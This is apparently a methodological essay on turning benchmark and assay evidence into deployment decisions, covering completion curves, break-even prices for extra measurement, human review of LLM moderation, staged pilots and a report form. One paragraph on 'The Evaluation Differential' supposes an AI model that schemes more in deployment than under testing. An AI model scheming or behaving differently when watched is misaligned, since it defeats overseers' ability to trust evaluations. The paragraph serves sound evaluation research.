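The correlation of 0.42 is also weak evidence about the proxy. The advertising slices come from one trial, so the true effect is the same in each, apart from chance differences in which people are in each slice. The correlation therefore mostly reflects noise that visits and conversions share, and is little help in predicting whether a different advertisement that raised visits would also raise conversions.

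In the video data, early watch time correlated slightly more strongly with the outcome than early sessions did (0.28 compared with 0.22), but using it to decide launches would have been worse than launching everything. It would have meant blocking four good changes and approving the one bad one. That is 25 correct decisions out of 30, or 83%, although the paper's table of decisions lists 97%.

Amudala acknowledges that simulated experiments lack the variety of real ones and recommends testing on companies' own records. Those records would need to include enough harmful changes to show whether the proxy detects them. If 10 of 100 past changes were harmful, a proxy that approved every change would be right 90% of the time, so a team should report separately how many of those 10 the proxy would have rejected.

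## Buying the missing measurement or deferring the decision

A team that can't decide every case from its evidence can measure the target for every case, add a cheaper measurement that settles some of them, or send the unclear cases to a person. It can also narrow its claim, or deploy in stages and watch the outcomes. Not every team has all these options. The software company can't learn whether a repair lasts 60 days without merging it, so the best it can do beforehand is have an engineer review the repair. The choice depends mainly on how expensive another measurement would be and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

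### The completion curve

Mansouri and Arai plot the share of cases that the evidence settles against the budget for additional measurements. They call the result a *completion curve*. Its height at budget b is the best that any affordable set of measurements can achieve:

Γ(b) = the largest Cert(E with U added), over all sets of measurements U costing at most b

The *completion cost* is the smallest budget at which the curve reaches a chosen share, such as 95%. Twenty possible measurements can be combined into more than a million sets, so a team usually adds measurements one at a time and plots the result.

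In the Tox21 replays, adding SR-MMP raised the decided share from 0.66% to 5.64%. For a team with 1,000 compounds, the seven original assays would leave about 993 undecided, and running the target assay, SR-p53, on all of those would take 993 assays. If the team ran SR-MMP on them first, about 944 would still need SR-p53, for a total of about 1,937 assays. SR-MMP would therefore save money only if it cost less than about a twentieth as much as SR-p53. A completion curve should include the target measurement among the options.

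Because small groups often agree by luck, a team should plot held-out decisions and give their error rate at each budget.

### Choosing the next measurement

The margin for what a benchmark leaves out was R·g, where g is the length of r, the part of the target's weights that the benchmark misses. Mansouri and Arai's rule picks the measurement that removes most of g² per unit of cost. Let q hold a measurement's weights and c its cost. The team subtracts from q the part that the benchmark already supplies, which leaves q′, and gives the measurement a score of

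(r·q′)² / (|q′|² × c)

For example, let Y = b + 0.8u + 0.6v, where the benchmark records b but not u or v. Then g² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

| | Records | New part | Cost | Removes from g² | Per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | u | u | 4 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Test B | 2b + v | v | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The rule selects Test B, but that test may not settle the decision. Suppose a candidate passes if Y is above 0.4, its prediction is 0.7 and R is 0.4. The margin is 0.4, so the candidate is undecided. Test B shrinks the margin to 0.32, which is still too wide. Test A shrinks it to 0.24, which is enough to pass the candidate if the prediction stays at 0.7. With a budget of 4, the team should buy Test A.

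A measurement that only repeats the benchmark has nothing left after the subtraction, so it removes nothing. A near copy is hardly better in practice, because noise, which the formula ignores, can easily hide the small amount of new information it adds.

Mansouri and Arai tested the rule on artificial data, adding three measurements in each case.

| How they chose the measurements | Share certified |
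|---|---|
| None added | 45.8% |
| Most uncertain, or most varied | 47.8% |
| Most like the benchmark | 54.0% |
| At random | 59.3% |
| By the rule | 70.8% |

The formula's predicted reduction correlated at 0.976 with the gain in certified share, while similarity to the benchmark correlated at −0.029. Choosing measurements at random beat the other common methods. A measurement can be highly uncertain but irrelevant to the target, and one that resembles the benchmark may mostly repeat it.

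The rule had a large advantage here because Mansouri and Arai gave it the target's exact weights, which a team rarely knows. For Tox21, they used SR-p53 labels instead. A trusted scientific model of the target could replace the labels, but a team with neither cannot tell a relevant measurement from one that is merely new.

Language-model benchmarks can overlap heavily. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that the six benchmarks on one public leaderboard carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Removing IFEval, which correlates least with the others, changes that figure most. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that five benchmarks could predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. A company that has run those five would learn little about a model's general ability from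 a sixth of the same kind, though Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running it may still reveal where the model fails. Even a benchmark that is independent of the others may not be relevant to the company.

Choosing one measurement at a time can also miss a measurement that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose a laboratory has ten assays, each informative for one class of chemical, and a test that identifies the class. The class test followed by the right assay would determine the toxicity of every chemical. But the class test alone gives no information about toxicity, so a rule that scores each measurement by its immediate benefit never picks it first. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) proves this for a general version of the example.

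Measurements can also be worth more together than separately. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, considers a target that is the sum of two independent quantities plus noise. If each quantity has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.01, the first measurement gives about 0.5 bits of information about the target and the second adds 3.3. A team that would pay for a measurement only if it gave at least one bit would buy neither, although the pair gives 3.8. Such cases may be uncommon, since Bingham found almost no loss from looking only one step ahead in 4,000 small problems with known best solutions. A team with few options can check all the pairs.

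### The break-even price

A measurement is worth buying if it costs less than the errors it prevents. With equal error costs, the highest price worth paying is

break-even price = false decisions avoided / cases deferred

in units of one false decision. The JARVIS replay gives (20.3 − 0.128)/97.54, or 20.7%. For Tox21, (1.19 − 0.027)/99.34 gives about 1.17%, and Mansouri and Arai report 1.18% from unrounded figures. If a wrong decision costs $10,000, measuring the target is worth up to about $2,070 per material in JARVIS and $118 per compound in Tox21.

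When a policy defers nearly every case, its break-even price is roughly the error rate of the simple rule it replaces, so these prices are little help in judging certification. Mansouri and Arai's cost comparison also leaves out the policy of measuring everything. In JARVIS, certify-then-acquire avoids 2.46 measurements per 100 materials but makes 0.128 false decisions, so it beats measuring everything only if a measurement costs more than 5.2% of what a false decision costs. That makes it the cheapest of the three policies at prices between 5.2% and 20.7%. In Tox21, it beats measuring everything only above about 4.1%, but following the majority without measuring is cheaper at any price above 1.18%, so certify-then-acquire is never the cheapest policy.

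The certification rule does not account for the cost of measurement. It defers a whole group because of one exception, even if the measurements would cost more than the errors. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes an older alternative called Chow's rule. If deferring costs a fraction c of an error, the rule defers a case only when the probability of a positive label lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 5%, a group with 1% active compounds would need no further tests.

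With two possible answers, Chow's rule never defers if c is above one half, because guessing the more likely answer then has a lower expected loss. The rule also needs accurate probabilities, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against using it when they are only estimates, as they usually are. A team can instead choose the threshold that gives the lowest total loss on calibration data, then evaluate that threshold on held-out cases.

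### When a false pass costs fifty times a false stop

With unequal costs, each kind of error gets its own weight:

break-even price = (cost of a false pass × false passes avoided + cost of a false stop × false stops avoided) / cases deferred

Mansouri and Arai vary the ratio of the two costs up to ten to one, but a screening team may face a larger ratio. Suppose that passing an active compound costs 50 units, stopping an inactive one costs 1, and 1,000 compounds fall into two groups.

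| Group | Compounds | Active | Cost of passing all | Cost of stopping all | Break-even price per compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 9 | 450 | 891 | 0.50 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 500 | 90 | 0.90 |

The value of a measurement is the loss it avoids compared with the best decision available without it. The majority rule passes every compound and makes 19 errors. If both kinds of error cost 1 unit, measuring every compound is worth 0.019 units per compound. With the higher cost, the majority rule loses 950 units, but a team that knows the costs would stop group B without measuring it and lose only 540 units in total. Measuring is therefore worth 0.54 units per compound. Using the majority rule as the comparison would give 0.95, which overstates the value.

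The average also hides a difference between the groups. At a price of 0.70, measuring all 1,000 compounds would lose money, but measuring only group B would cost 70 units and save 90.

### Sending unclear cases to a person

The same arithmetic applies to human review. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied content moderation, in which a language model decides whether posts break a platform's rules and can pass doubtful cases to a person. They set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error, so review is worth its cost only if the model is wrong in more than about 64% of the cases it passes on.

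For GPT-4o-mini, the reported cost is $127 with no reviews, $132 to $138 with simple rules based on the model's uncertainty, and $38 with a rule trained on labelled mistakes. The $38 cannot be the full cost, because the test set had 150 errors and reviewing exactly those would cost 0.64 × $127, or $81. The formula omits the cost of each error that a reviewer catches and then subtracts that cost as well, so it counts the saving twice.

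With each saving counted once, the trained rule's 148 reviews cost about $80 and the errors it missed cost about $40, for a total of roughly $120, only slightly below the cost of having no reviews. The best of the simple rules required 331 reviews, which would cost about $179 before counting any errors it missed. The trained rule is much better at finding mistakes, but even good deferral saves little at this price per review. These figures assume reviewers never make mistakes.

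A system can try a cheaper step before sending a case to a human reviewer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), when a language-model judge is uncertain, it searches the web for evidence and judges the case again. Only the cases that remain uncertain go to a human reviewer.

### Evidence already on file

Before paying for a new measurement, a team should check the data it already has. Every Tox21 compound has a known chemical structure, which the seven-assay evidence leaves out. Mansouri and Arai's classifier, which used structure as well as the assays, decided 92.0% of held-out compounds with 0.95% false decisions. Trained on the assays alone, it decided only 1.55% of them.

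The jump from 1.55% exaggerates the value of structure. The majority rule decides every compound using only the seven assays and is right 98.8% of the time, so a classifier with accurate probabilities should have been confident about most compounds without the structure. A fairer baseline is the majority rule with a random 8% of compounds deferred, where about 1.09% of decisions would be false. Structure and better-chosen deferrals together reduce that to 0.95%.

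The table shows the results for 10,000 compounds if the team runs SR-p53 on every compound it defers. The 0.95% is treated as a share of all held-out compounds, as in the other replays.

| Policy | False decisions | SR-p53 assays |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 119 | 0 |
| Classifier with structure | 95 | 800 |
| Certify-then-acquire | 3 | 9,934 |
| Measure everything | 0 | 10,000 |

Measuring everything is cheapest if an assay costs less than about 1% of what a false decision costs, the classifier is cheapest between 1% and 3%, and following the majority is cheapest above that. The 3% figure is rough because it depends on a difference of only 24 errors.

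### Narrowing the claim

A smaller claim may need no new measurement. In the earlier example, 2% of the coding agent's short repairs failed and 12% of its long ones did. The software company could limit its claim to short repairs, stating that at most 5% of them will fail, and keep reviewing the long ones. If it chose the dividing line between short and long after seeing these failures, it would have to test the new claim on other repairs.

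In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) sort safety claims by how well they hold up when a model behaves differently in testing and deployment. A claim that the model can do something under the test conditions still holds. An estimate of how often it does so in deployment becomes weaker, and a claim that the rate is below a limit can become false. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the limit is 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25%. An auditor who doesn't know the size of that effect can still report the 5%, but only as a rate under the test conditions.

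### Deploying in stages

A team can also collect target labels by deploying on a small scale. Srivastava (2026) argues in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* that evidence from a closely supervised stage should not count as evidence for a less supervised one, such as merging without review.

A pilot can also succeed without exposing a problem that appears at larger scale. Srivastava gives an invented example of an agent that issues refunds. One refund attempt in 100 is unsafe and costs $200 if nobody stops it, and the company accepts losses of up to $300,000 a year. Reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. A pilot with 300 refunds a day would lose $219,000 a year without any reviewers, which is within the limit. At 1,644 refunds a day, the company would have to stop 75% of unsafe attempts to stay within the limit, but its reviewers would see too few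 refunds to stop more than 31%.

Small stages are important when labels arrive late. To support its 5% limit while tolerating four failures, the software company needs 181 unreviewed merges. If it made them all in one week and the true failure rate were 20%, about 36 bad repairs would reach customers before the company had a full count. Smaller batches would limit the damage but take longer. The company should pick each batch at random from the repairs the claim covers, since engineers would otherwise tend to pick easy ones. It should also decide in advance which records to keep. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and the amount of use that produced them may be unrecoverable if nobody collects it from the start.

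The evidence can go out of date while the company waits. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 scored job interviews conducted by an AI agent. They estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, uncertainty about the agent's reliability would be as large as the biggest change they saw around a software release. The range on that estimate is 1 to 21 weeks, and other agents may change more slowly. Still, a 60-day label takes almost nine weeks, so the company should freeze the agent's version during the trial where it can. It should also keep some of the same reviewers throughout, because two reviewers in the study differed by 0.79 standard deviations when scoring the same batches.

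A trial is worth paying for only if some result would change what the company does. Suppose the company estimates a 70% chance that dropping review would save $100,000 and a 30% chance that it would lose $200,000. Dropping review now has an expected gain of $10,000. If the company could first learn which outcome would occur, it would drop review only when doing so saves money, for an expected gain of $70,000. Even a perfect trial is therefore worth at most the $60,000 difference, and a real one is worth less because its result can be wrong.

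### A one-page report form

Published evaluations often omit the information needed for these calculations. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined more than 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. They also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

A deployment decision form can be short if each entry bears on the action. *From More to Better* (2026) recommends giving every evaluation a clear role in decision-making, though not every evaluation has to determine whether a system launches. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) accepts "not measured" as an answer in its template because it shows readers what the evidence doesn't cover. If a language-model judge supplied any labels, *When evaluation becomes intervention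 in clinical AI* (2026) asks for the judge's exact version and prompts, the full table of its agreements and disagreements with clinicians on yes-or-no questions, and the rules for excluded cases.

The form below combines these requests with the quantities that E-zClap's BenchCert calculates. The last column fills it in for the Tox21 replay.

| Entry | What to report | Tox21 replay |
|---|---|---|
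| Action and target | The decision, the target label, when it arrives, and the cost of each error | Stop a compound if SR-p53 is active; errors count equally |
| Evidence | Every input the rule may use, with versions and settings | Results of seven nuclear-receptor assays |
| Cases | The population, how the team drew the sample, and exclusions | Compounds with all eight labels, split at random |
| Share settled | The decided share and the rule behind it | 0.66%, from unanimous groups of at least 50 |
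| Error on held-out targets | False passes and false stops, out of all cases and out of decided ones | 0.027% of all, about 4% of decided; no split by type |
| Simplest alternative | The same figures for a rule that needs no new measurement | Following the majority: 1.19% of all |
| Controls run | What the team shuffled or removed, and the result | Shuffled labels when choosing extra assays reduced the gain, by an unstated amount; certificates not tested |
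| Price of settling the rest | The number of open cases, the actual price of a measurement and the break-even price | 99.34% open; actual price not given; break-even 1.18% of a false decision |
| Next measurement | The best option and the share it would settle | SR-MMP, for a total of 5.64%; SR-p53 itself settles all |
| Limits of the claim | Untested populations and outcomes, and when to repeat the evaluation | New chemical families and harm to people not tested; no repeat date |
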